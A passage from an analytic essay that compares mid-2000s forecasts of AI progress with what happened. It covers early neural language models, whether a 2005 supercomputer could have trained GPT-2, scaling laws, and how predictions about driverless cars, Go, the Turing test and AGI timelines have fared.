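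Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended the plan in a reply he described as 75% his honest opinion and 25% devil's advocate. He granted that the plan was very bad but said the alternatives might be worse. He doubted that it had sped up the race much, guessing that DeepMind's founders expected MIRI to fail. He also claimed that superintelligence "doesn't require much compute, just ideas", and that people are already making progress on those ideas. If he is right, a new method could still cause a sudden jump, and it could come from a group with few computers.

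The human brain gives this view some support, since it is a general intelligence that runs on very little power and learns from one lifetime of experience. Nobody has reproduced its method, so a better design than current ones is possible. But evolution needed an enormous amount of trial and error to find that method, and people may not find one like it soon.

Most recent progress has come from scaling, which means training larger programs of a known kind with more data and computing power. This is strong evidence against the idea that a small team with a private insight was the most likely route to general intelligence. It is also evidence against Yudkowsky's December 2008 claim, as summarized in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, that real progress requires truly understanding what one is trying to make. A commenter replied in 2012 that machine learning routinely produces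 programs that nobody understands and that outperform the alternatives. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth in his own chapter, where he wrote that better hardware reduces the understanding a builder needs.

Gradual progress is much weaker evidence against rapid self-improvement. Each time Fermi moved the rod, his instruments showed a modest rise that levelled off, until the last time. An observer who knew only the earlier readings would have expected the last rise to level off too. Likewise, human researchers would have made steady gains for years whether or not a threshold lay ahead. Measuring how much AI systems speed up the research that improves them would give more direct evidence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that AI is increasingly helping with such research, which was not true in any important sense in 2008, so people can now begin to estimate an effect that Yudkowsky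 and Hanson could only argue about.

Scaling doesn't rule out a sudden jump from a new method. As existing systems improve, a new method has less distance to cover to reach human-level AI, so the jump would be smaller. But companies have also built huge numbers of computers to scale up the old methods, and anyone who found a much more efficient method could run it on far more hardware than existed in 2005, which could make the jump larger.

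## What was missing: ideas, computing power or data?

The forecasts of the mid-2000s depended on what people thought AI lacked. McCarthy thought it lacked ideas, and that computers had long been powerful enough. Kurzweil and Moravec thought it mainly lacked computing power, and that the programs would follow. Goertzel thought a small team with the right design could succeed on the computers of the time. The history of language models (programs that assign probabilities to sequences of words, and so can predict or generate text) is a good test of these views, because one can estimate how much computing power and text a given model needed and check whether anyone had that much in 2005.

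### What researchers had by 2008

Most language models of the period were *n-gram models*, which estimate the next word from a table of how often each short sequence of words occurs in a large body of text. They learn nothing about one sequence from similar ones, so training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" hardly raises the probability they assign to "A dog was running in a room".

Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues used a neural network to fix this in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003). Their program gives each word a list of 30 to 100 numbers, which start out random. The network takes the lists for the previous few words and computes the probability that each word in its vocabulary comes next. After each word of training text, the program adjusts both the network and the lists to make the actual next word more probable. Words that occur in similar places, such as "cat" and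 "dog", end up with similar lists, so what the network learns about one carries over to the other. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, also learned lists of this kind and trained by predicting the next word.

The 2003 results were good but not dramatic. Bengio and colleagues measured perplexity, where a score of 100 means a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. After training on 800,000 words, their best network, averaged with an n-gram model, scored 252, while the best n-gram model alone scored 312. On 14 million words of news the gap narrowed to 109 against 117, and training the network took three weeks on 40 processors. A reader could reasonably have concluded that, given enough text, n-gram tables would do almost as well with a tiny fraction of the computation.

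Google had enough text. Franz and Brants (2006), in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, wrote that its translation team had found "no data like more data" and had collected just over a trillion words from public web pages. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, trained n-gram models on up to two trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks). The largest model held 300 billion word sequences. When a sequence was missing from the model, the program looked up a shorter one and applied a fixed penalty. Even with so much text, sequences were often missing. One table of three-word sequences, derived from a trillion words, had no entry for more than 30% of the sequences it was tested on.

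Neural networks had a different problem. Those with many layers were hard to train. The standard method compares the network's answer with the right one and works backwards, adjusting each layer to reduce the error, but the adjustments were often too small to be useful by the time it reached the early layers. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh got around this with *deep belief networks*, which they trained one layer at a time. Each layer learned to model the patterns in the output of the layer below, and then they adjusted the whole network together. The resulting network misread 1.25% of a standard set of handwritten digits, slightly fewer than rival general-purpose methods. Osindero spoke about his work with Hinton at the Dartmouth anniversary that July.

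Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun argued in 2007 that AI would need deep networks, because shallow ones can require an impractical number of parts. A standard example is a circuit that reports whether an odd number of its 20 inputs are on. A chain of 19 simple components can do this, each combining one more input with the answer so far. A two-layer circuit with a separate component for each input pattern that has an odd number on needs 2¹⁹, or 524,288, of those components. The argument partly answers McCarthy's complaint that learning programs had very limited formats. But it concerns what a network can represent, and does not show that training would find the compact solution.

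The hardware for this work was also getting cheaper. In 2007 Nvidia, a maker of graphics chips, released CUDA, which let programmers use its chips for general calculation. A graphics chip performs the same simple calculation on many numbers at once, which is most of what running a neural network involves. Around then, a desktop PC with two high-end graphics chips could perform just over 10¹² calculations a second, according to TechRadar's *Blue Gene /L retains top supercomputer title*. The three-week run of 2003 needed roughly 4 × 10¹⁵ calculations, by the usual rule of six per connection for each word. At full speed, which graphics chips rarely reach, that PC could have finished the run in just over an hour.

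Small academic groups had therefore supplied several ideas behind later systems. This gives some support to Goertzel's view that a few people could supply what the field lacked. But these groups weren't trying to design a whole mind, and none of the AGI projects had based its design on their ideas.

### What came later

Image recognition lacked labelled examples. In 2009 Fei-Fei Li's team released ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs labelled by paid internet workers. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a network called AlexNet on 1.2 million of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* recounts that the training took five to six days on two graphics chips, and that AlexNet did much better than earlier programs. Its creators suggested that they could improve it simply by waiting for faster chips and bigger data sets.

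Training deep networks one layer at a time, the technique that had revived interest in them in 2006, turned out to be unnecessary once researchers had more labelled data, more computing power and two fairly simple tricks. One was a simpler response function for the artificial neurons, which kept the adjustments made during training from fading. The other was randomly switching neurons off during training, which made the network less likely to memorise its examples. This outcome favours Kurzweil and Moravec over McCarthy, at least for vision.

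Work on language needed a bigger change of design. Many of the best neural language models of the mid-2010s used the LSTM, a 1997 design that processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of it. In 2014 researchers working on translation added *attention*, in which the network calculates how relevant each word is to the one it is processing and combines information from all the words, weighted by relevance. To interpret "they" in Kassan's sentence about the parade permit, for example, it can give large weights to "group" and "advocated". In 2017 a team at Google introduced the *transformer*, which drops the running memory and relies on attention. It can process all the words of a training text at once, so it makes much better use of a computer with many processors.

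In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published *scaling laws*, which describe how a language model's error falls as its developers use more computing. A common form is

error = *E* + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *C* is the computation used in training, *E* is a floor that more computing cannot lower, and *a* and *b* are constants found by experiment. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured *b* as 0.093 for a modern transformer. Ten times as much computing therefore removes only about 19% of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes about 1,700 times as much. This looks like a terrible return to anyone who doesn't already know that small reductions in error can bring new abilities.

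### Could a computer of 2005 have trained GPT-2?

GPT-2 could continue a prompt with several fluent paragraphs, though it often lost the thread. It was nowhere near human-level AI, but it helped convince people that large language models were worth building. Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, asked why nobody had trained it in 2005 on BlueGene/L, the fastest computer in the world, which IBM had built for the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The time needed is

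10²¹ FLOP ÷ (2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) ≈ 3.6 million seconds ≈ 41 days

where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers.

The speed figure is sound. TOP500's *November 2005* (2005), a ranking of supercomputers, lists BlueGene/L at 280.6 trillion calculations per second on Linpack, a standard test. That was 76% of the machine's theoretical peak, according to Tom's Hardware's *It's a 'three-peat' for IBM's BlueGene/L in the Top 500 Supercomputers list*. But Linpack solves a large set of equations, which suits supercomputers unusually well, and training a network would have been slower. At a third of the tested speed, training GPT-2 would have taken about four months.

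The total of 10²¹ FLOP is less certain. Dynomight chose it as a round number among estimates from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says that OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week. At a peak speed of about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, those chips could have performed at most 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Real runs achieve only part of the peak, so 10²¹ is reasonable. (Dynomight dates GPT-2 to 2018, a year too early, but this doesn't affect the calculation.)

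| Training run | FLOP | BlueGene/L at its tested speed | At a third of that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network of Bengio and colleagues, 2003 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 15 seconds | 45 seconds |
| GPT-2, lowest estimate | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 8 days | 24 days |
| GPT-2, round figure | 10²¹ | 41 days | 4 months |
| GPT-2, highest estimate | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 103 days | 10 months |
| A model the size of GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2,260 years | 6,800 years |

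The GPT-2 rows lend some support to McCarthy's view of computing power. The GPT-4 row is strong evidence against his view and against the small AGI projects, since nobody could have trained a model of that size in 2005, even with complete instructions. OpenAI has not published the GPT-4 figure, so that row uses an outside estimate, but even a tenfold error would not change the conclusion.

The top row shows that language researchers used very little computing power. BlueGene/L, at its 2005 speed, could have done more than 100,000 times as much computation in the three weeks that the 2003 run took.

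### What the calculation leaves out

To train GPT-2, BlueGene/L would have had to hold the model in memory. GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, and a typical training method stores four values for each, or about 24 gigabytes. TechRadar gives BlueGene/L's total memory as 32 tebibytes, more than a thousand times as much. But that memory was spread over 65,536 processors, so each had half a gigabyte. Each copy of the model would have needed the memory of at least 45 processors, and intermediate results would have needed more.

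Those processors would have had to exchange results constantly. They had fast connections, since BlueGene/L used five separate networks, according to Engadget's *IBM's Blue Gene/L* (2005). Bengio and colleagues had already split a language model across a cluster of 64 processors, and communication took only a fifteenth of the time. Their network was far simpler than a transformer, so splitting GPT-2 across thousands of processors would have been a serious programming project, but probably feasible.

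There was very probably enough text in 2005, though a reader of Dynomight's essay doubted this. Few people had access to that text. OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text, contains about nine billion tokens, and Google's 2006 collection was more than a hundred times larger. But Google published only counts of short word sequences, which can't teach a model to use what came several paragraphs earlier. For GPT-2, OpenAI selected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Reddit opened only in June 2005, so an earlier team would have needed another way to find well-written pages. Public collections came later. In *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl*, Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen describe a 2014 model built from 975 billion tokens of freely available web text.

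The calculation is most misleading about experiments, because 41 days is the time for one successful run by people who already know the design. If finding the design had taken a hundred full-size attempts, BlueGene/L would have needed eleven years to run them. Researchers normally avoid this by testing ideas on small models first, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Small tests would therefore have understated the value of the new design, although even an eightfold saving is large enough to notice.

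Failed experiments also cost money. Dynomight says BlueGene/L cost $290 million, but cites no source. Spread over a five-year life, 41 days of use would have cost about $6.5 million, without electricity or staff. Karpathy puts the cost of the 2019 run at about $43,000, which is 150 times less. On these rough figures, a hundred attempts would have cost $650 million in 2005 and $4.3 million in 2019. Although a fast enough machine already existed, the price difference supports Moravec's argument that cheap computing makes programs easier to find.

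It is hard to imagine anyone paying for this in 2005. Livermore had bought the machine for work on nuclear weapons. Applicants would have needed several months of its time to train a kind of network that had beaten a table of counts by 8% on its largest test. They could have promised only a program that writes plausible text.

### How much better methods would have helped

Karpathy's nanochat project shows what people in 2005 could have done with the knowledge of 2026. According to its documentation on Mintlify, a run in January 2026 beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests using 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a twentieth of Dynomight's figure for GPT-2 itself. At its tested speed, BlueGene/L could have done that much computation in 1.8 days.

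Better text accounts for much of this kind of improvement. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models that paired designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same period. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text cut the computing needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest design cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 15, less than the 44 that multiplying the two would give.

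Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. They think its main contribution was to make larger amounts of computing usable, because big training runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory. If so, a measurement on small models misses most of that contribution.

These comparisons also start from GPT-2, which used the transformer, whereas a team in 2005 would have had the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the computing levels of 2017, the LSTM needed about 77 times as much computing as a modern transformer for the same result. At the much higher levels of 2023, it needed 352 times as much as even an early transformer. GPT-2's training falls between those levels. If the LSTM would have needed 100 times as much computing to match it, BlueGene/L would have taken eleven years instead of 41 days. Such a large difference from one missing idea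 is good evidence for McCarthy's view that the field needed new ideas.

The size of the penalty is uncertain, because the LSTMs in those experiments had at most about 20 million adjustable numbers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds the study's argument plausible but notes that it extrapolates over five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues add that people have spent years learning to scale transformers well and very little time learning to scale LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

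They found more broadly that the value of an idea depends on the computing power available. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models they could account for a factor of less than 100, but when they extrapolated to the largest models of 2023 they got a factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that came from the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. This is a serious problem for the view that a small project could succeed soon. If three people at Novamente had thought of the transformer in 2005, they would have got only a small part of its benefit on the computers they could afford.

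Nobody can say with confidence how much current methods would reduce the 2,260 years that the table gives for GPT-4 on BlueGene/L. The best guess in Epoch AI's article is that the computing needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, three years of progress after GPT-4 would cut the time to a little over two years. The low end of the range gives 280 years, and the high end about a week. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that even estimates that seem to agree measure different things, such as the cost of training a model and the cost of running one.

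Some of the recent savings in computation would not have been available in 2005. In *distillation*, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, so someone must train the larger one first. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's abilities using 3% of the training computation.

### Why it took until the 2010s

Hinton has said in lectures that neural networks disappointed people in the 1980s because the labelled data sets were thousands of times too small and the computers were millions of times too slow. He also blamed bad starting values for the connections and the wrong response function for the neurons. His account fits AlexNet very well, and it mostly favours the people who watched computing trends, since the two mistakes in method were easy to correct. It fits language models less well. They learn to predict the next word, which the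 text itself supplies, so they don't need labels, and Google already had more than enough text in 2006.

According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, with another age of research starting in 2026. On this account, people had to find methods worth scaling before they could scale them. This is closer to McCarthy's view, though the research took about eight years rather than the centuries McCarthy thought possible.

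Dynomight thinks the main thing missing was the knowledge that scale would work. He imagines civilisation collapsing and people later rebuilding the technology of 2005, remembering only that 10²¹ FLOP is enough to train a useful language model. He expects they would build one sooner than we did. Engineers planning the moon landing in 1961 understood the physics and knew what success would look like, so a government could justify paying for it. People working on language models in 2000 did not know how to improve them, what a good one would cost or how useful it would be.

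Google's experience is good evidence that belief in scale was not enough. Its translation team believed in more data, had the computers and the text, and increased its training data by a factor of several hundred. But the team was scaling up a table of counts. This improved translation, but no amount of text would have turned the table into GPT-2, because it used only a few words at a time and could not learn that similar words are used in similar ways. Nobody in 2006 had a reason to believe in scaling neural networks in particular, and the evidence from 2003 offered little support for it.

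That belief came from experiments that people could afford. Dynomight describes a cycle in which cheaper computing allowed more experiments, promising results attracted researchers and money, and these produced better ideas and larger experiments. For example, AlexNet, built by three people with two graphics chips, persuaded much of the field to take deep networks seriously. Moravec's argument that programs improve as researchers get faster machines fits this cycle better than McCarthy's claim that computing power was not the obstacle. But Moravec's argument doesn't provide a date, because nobody could have known in 2005 how many experiments it would take to find something worth scaling.

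## How the forecasts compare with what happened

Most of the general forecasts from the mid-2000s can't be scored yet because their dates are still in the future. The dates of a few narrow forecasts from the same years have passed, so those can be checked.

### A left turn in traffic

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), a book about which work computers would take over, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave the example of a driver turning left across oncoming traffic. Because so many things affect the turn, they found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would let a computer drive as a person does (quoted in Frey and Osborne, *The Future of Employment*, 2013).

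A year earlier the two men and David Autor, another economist, had divided work into routine tasks, which follow a fixed procedure, and nonroutine tasks, which don't. They expected computers to take over the routine ones, because a programmer can write the procedure down. Karen Levy (2021) writes in *RoboTruckers* that they thought truck driving was safe because it was nonroutine. They quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who said that lessons in the theory of the motorcar can't replace a driver's skill. Kapor relied on the same idea of tacit knowledge when he bet against Kurzweil.

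The left turn did stay hard for a long time. Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike* explains that an "unprotected" left, with no green arrow to hold back the other cars, is one of the hardest manoeuvres for human drivers too. In 2015 John Leonard, a roboticist at MIT, filmed his commute to collect situations that would confuse a machine, including a left turn in traffic. In 2017 Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said safe left turns would take five to ten years to perfect, because cars could not reliably predict what other drivers and pedestrians would do (Eponymous Pickle's *Avoiding Left Turns* (2017) reprints the report).

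By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's research, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that they had 15 crashes with injuries between vehicles at intersections, whereas human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance on the same streets. These are the company's figures, and the 404 is an estimate. They also don't separate left turns from other intersection crashes, and a car can be routed to make fewer left turns. But the difference is 27-fold, so it would still be large even if the estimate were fairly inaccurate.

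The forecast failed, but Levy and Murnane were probably right to doubt that anyone could discover the rules drivers follow. Engineers never wrote down a complete set. Levy and Murnane assumed that a computer would need those rules, but self-driving cars rely heavily on programs that learn from examples, so it no longer matters much whether anyone can state how a driver decides.

Frank Levy disliked how people retold his forecast. A 2011 book by his MIT colleague Erik Brynjolfsson singled it out, and by 2015 a journalist was summarising it as a claim that driverless cars were impossible (Aeppel 2015, *What Clever Robots Mean for Jobs*). The forecast's wording, "hard to imagine", is weaker than "impossible", and Levy still maintained that automation would spread more slowly than many people predicted. The economist Daniel Susskind thinks the error was common, and that forecasts based on dividing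 jobs into tasks have often underestimated machines. He points out that a type of driverless car appeared two years after the 2003 paper. That was the year Stanley crossed the desert, where there was no oncoming traffic, so Susskind's example is weaker evidence against the forecast than Waymo's record.

### Dates for driverless cars

Carmakers made the opposite mistake. In January 2008, two months after DARPA's race on city streets, General Motors announced that it would test driverless cars by 2015 and have them on the road around 2018. "This is not science fiction," its head of research, Larry Burns, told the Associated Press (*GM researching driverless cars*, 2008). His plan was narrower than the headlines suggested, because owners would probably be able to choose a driverless mode on highways first and would still drive on local streets themselves, according to the New York Sun's *Driverless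 Cars May Hit the Road Within a Decade*.

Even the narrow version of the forecast failed, because the car General Motors was selling by 2018 could steer itself on highways but still needed the driver to watch the road. Sebastian Thrun, whose team had won the desert race, had been more cautious. He called GM's plan "technically attainable" but was not confident that driverless cars would be on the roads within a decade, according to Engadget's *GM plans to have driverless cars on the road by 2018* (2008). Waymo opened a taxi service without safety drivers to the public in October 2020, almost three years after that decade ended, so his caution was justified.

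Later forecasts were no better. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project after Thrun, once hoped driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence. Brooks noted that Urmson later expected them to spread slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years". Aeppel's article contains two forecasts that were wrong in opposite directions. Leonard, then 49, said driverless cars would not be able to navigate busy city streets in his lifetime. Henrik Christensen, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, said most truck drivers would no longer have those jobs within ten years.

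By September 2026 Waymo was serving 14 American cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The state regulator's data for California show about 1.5 million driverless rides that month, though nearly half of the miles were driven without a passenger (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Driverless cars took 15 years to get from a successful desert run to a public service in one metropolitan area, and 21 years to reach 14 cities. That delay, for only one job, is a reason for caution about using a demonstration to predict when AI will pass the employment test.

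### Go, and being right for the wrong reason

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had helped build Deep Blue, made the best-known successful forecast of the period. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he wrote that "a world-champion-level Go machine can be built within 10 years". At the time, the best Go programs could not beat good human players, and critics said no program would ever challenge the best. In March 2016, a year and a half before Hsu's deadline, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

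Hsu based his date on expected gains in hardware speed. Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions per second. Hsu estimated that a single chip of 2007 could be 100 times as fast, that combining 480 of them would multiply the speed by another 100, and that ten years of improvement in chips would multiply it by 100 again. The resulting machine would be a million times as fast as Deep Blue and could search more than 100 trillion positions per second. With methods for skipping hopeless moves and reusing earlier analysis, he thought that would be enough to beat any human at Go by brute force.

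Silver and Hassabis (2016) report in *AlphaGo* that their program examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, so it could ignore most of the possibilities. The first network learned from 30 million moves by human experts until it could predict an expert's move 57% of the time, and then improved by playing against versions of itself. Even without search, this network beat the best programs that relied on enormous searches.

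Nobody built Hsu's machine, so AlphaGo's victory neither supports his reasoning nor shows that the machine would have failed. A forecast of a date comes true if any method succeeds in time, even one the forecaster never considered. Using Hsu's method to predict when brute force would solve some other problem, just because his date was right, would mean relying on an untested argument.

McCarthy thought Go programs played badly because their designers did not understand how people analyse a position. AlphaGo's designers never had to write such an analysis, because its networks learned to judge positions from games. But the designers did need new methods, so he was right that faster computers running the programs of 2007 were not enough.

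### The general forecasts

The general forecasts fall into the same groups, but several are harder to score.

| Forecast | Date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, 2000: its AI surpasses human intelligence | Probably 2008 or 2010, 2020 at the latest | Failed |
| Goertzel, 2006: a singularity, "if we really tried" | 2016 | Date passed, condition not met |
| Six of 123 voters at Dartmouth, 2006: machines simulate all of human intelligence | 2016 | Failed |
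| Kurzweil, 2005: $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second | About 2020 | Failed |
| Bostrom, 1998: the best supercomputer reaches 10¹⁷ operations per second | 2015–2024 | Came true in 2018 |
| AGI-09 median, 2009: even odds that AI passes a third-grade exam | 2030 | Happened early |
| Legg: even odds of AGI | 2028 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 2002: a computer passes a strict Turing test | 2029 | Not yet due |
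| AGI-09 median, 2009: even odds that AI passes the Turing test | 2040 | Depends on the version of the test |
| Bainbridge median, 2005: the means exist to build a machine equivalent to a brain | 2085 | Not yet due |
| "Never" | None | Can fail but can't come true |

The Singularity Institute's forecast is the clearest failure. Its whole range of dates, not just its best guess, had passed by the end of 2020. Yudkowsky had hurried because he feared a nanotechnology war, which did not happen either.

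Goertzel can reply that nobody made the effort he asked for. By 2020 companies had spent far more on AI than he requested, but on other designs. Because his forecast was conditional on work that nobody did, the outcome can't refute it, although it would have misled anyone who used it to plan for 2016.

Forecasts of hardware alone did better, except for Kurzweil's price forecast. The supercomputer Summit reached 10¹⁷ operations per second on the standard Linpack test in 2018, within Bostrom's range. A machine first reached 10¹⁸ in 2022, three years after the date in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. Each of the Google chips that trained GPT-2 in 2019 performed at most about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, roughly a hundredth of what Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy in 2020. By Moravec's lower estimate, one such chip already had the computing power of a human brain.

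AI reached the school-exam milestone earlier than forecast. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that its language model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, which is harder than any exam set for nine-year-olds. One respondent to the AGI-09 survey had warned that language processing might get a program through a school exam without making it as intelligent as a child. That warning now looks perceptive, since GPT-4 could discuss contract law but couldn't do physical tasks that children can, such as tying a shoelace.

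In the Dartmouth vote, only the six people who chose "within 10 years" have been proved wrong. The other 117 chose later dates or "never", and only the arrival of human-level AI could have proved them wrong by 2026.

### Has a machine passed the Turing test?

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the best-known recent experiment. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. A judge who couldn't tell them apart would pick the program half the time. Judges picked the language model GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers instructed it to adopt a particular human persona, and 36% of the time without those instructions. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

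Turing's 1950 forecast about the test assumed five minutes of questioning, so this is a pass on a reasonable reading of his proposal. The 73% figure means that judges found the program more convincing than the actual people. But a short conversation can hide much of a program's limits, since almost a quarter of judges preferred ELIZA, which mostly turns their own words into questions.

A test based on five minutes of small talk is shorter than the hour's conversation that the respondents at AGI-09 had in mind, and shorter still than the two-hour interviews required by the strict terms of Kurzweil's bet. It also does little to address Kapor's objection about tacit knowledge.

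If a program meets the strict terms by the end of 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date and partly right about the method. He expected the machine to gain its knowledge by reading, as language models do. He also expected its design to come from scanning and understanding the brain, but engineers developed the transformer without doing that.

### Jobs and brains

Machines have not passed the employment test, although the fraction of ordinary jobs they can do acceptably has clearly risen since 2005. In some cities, they can now drive taxis acceptably. But many of the jobs on Nilsson's list, such as dishwasher and home health aide, need a robot that can handle objects in unfamiliar places, and no robot does those jobs as reliably as ordinary workers.

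Non-physical work is harder to judge. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions whose answers had not been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to support a general conclusion, but they suggest that doing the steps of a job and judging whether the result is good are separate abilities, both of which a worker needs.

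Nilsson would probably have liked the generality of language models. The same program can translate, write software and answer legal questions when a user asks it to, which makes it closer to the teachable general program he wanted than anything that existed in 2005. Waymo's driver is a specialized system of the kind he argued against.

Brain equivalence is much further away. Nobody has emulated a human brain or come close to mapping its wiring. Progress in AI since 2005 has hardly affected the forecast in Bainbridge's survey, because that progress came from training networks on text and images, not from learning how brains work. The survey's forecast of 2085 could prove right and still be no use for predicting when machines would be able to do people's work.

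### The dispute over AGI in 2026

The ARC Prize foundation designs tests of whether machines can handle problems they haven't seen before. In March 2026 it released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that people can solve, and the best AI system scored about 0.5%. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September OpenAI's newest model, Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard supporting software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the test, while ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

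Both statements can be true, because learning new games quickly is one of the abilities AGI requires, and a high score on one test does not show that a program has the others. The model scored 62.7%, which is the fair figure for comparing models, and 99.9% with well-designed help. Some of the remaining difficulty was therefore in keeping track of what had happened rather than in working out the rules.

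Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 definition doesn't settle the dispute. The leading models of 2026 solve varied problems in varied contexts, and Astra's results are good evidence that it can learn to solve at least some problems nobody had in mind when it was built. People still argue about whether such models have the self-understanding and self-control that the definition also requires. Because the definition sets no level of ability, someone can call these models AGI without claiming that they could replace an accountant, though they plainly fall short of Nilsson's standard.

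In 2006, no system could apply a skill to a new task. Researchers often wrote as if breadth were the hard part and human-level performance would follow once a machine had it. Machines have since become broad while remaining unreliable at some things that people find easy, which would have surprised many people in 2006.

### What one outcome can show about a probability

Legg's forecast comes due at the end of 2028, and whatever happens will not prove him right or wrong. He gave AGI even odds of arriving by then. Suppose that a sceptic gave it 5%, and that an observer thinks the two forecasters equally credible. If AGI hasn't arrived, the sceptic had given that outcome a probability of 95% and Legg had given it 50%. The observer should then favour the sceptic by

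0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9 to 1

If AGI has arrived, the observer should favour Legg by

0.50 ÷ 0.05 = 10 to 1

Either result is evidence about which forecaster had better judgement, but it refutes neither forecast. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. People who said "never" gave a forecast of 0%, unless they meant only "very unlikely".

Some outcomes are very weak evidence of which forecast was better. The median respondent at AGI-09 gave a 10% chance that a program would pass the Turing test by 2020, and none passed an hour-long test by then. That outcome favors a forecast of 1% over the median forecast by only 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1 to 1.

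Forecasters normally test their probabilities over many forecasts, because about ten in every hundred events that they call 10% likely should happen. This doesn't work for the arrival of AGI. AI Impacts lists seven surveys in which the median date for a 10% chance of AGI falls in the 2020s, but all seven concern the same event, so they can't be scored as seven separate forecasts. The nearest substitute is the record on narrower questions, such as Go and driverless cars, which includes large errors in both directions.

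### Forecasts made in 2026

The median dates have moved surprisingly little. Respondents at AGI-09 gave a median of 2040 for the Turing test, and those at the Oxford conference of 2011 gave 2050 for a machine that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median of 2050 from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts, and AI Impacts' latest survey has a median of 2042.

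The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They gave that a median chance of 80%, which implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so the date by which they thought AGI as likely as not must be later. The definition is also very demanding, because AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A machine that matched a typical worker in nine-tenths of those occupations would not meet it, even though it would change the economy enormously.

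The wording of a question can move such dates by decades. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, the median was at least 2056 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but at least 2106 for automating occupations. These should be nearly the same event, since an occupation consists of tasks. The difference between 2042 and 2050 therefore can't be treated as meaningful without first comparing the questions.

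Even so, the dates have stayed stable enough that the expected wait is now much shorter. A forecaster who always said "in thirty years" would have predicted 2039 in 2009 and 2056 in 2026. The newer surveys don't show a shift that large, although their respondents were less committed to AGI than the people at AGI-09.

### How the participants judged themselves

Several people who were prominent in 2004–2008 have since said they misjudged how far AI research was from general intelligence. Most of them said so in the months after ChatGPT made language models famous.

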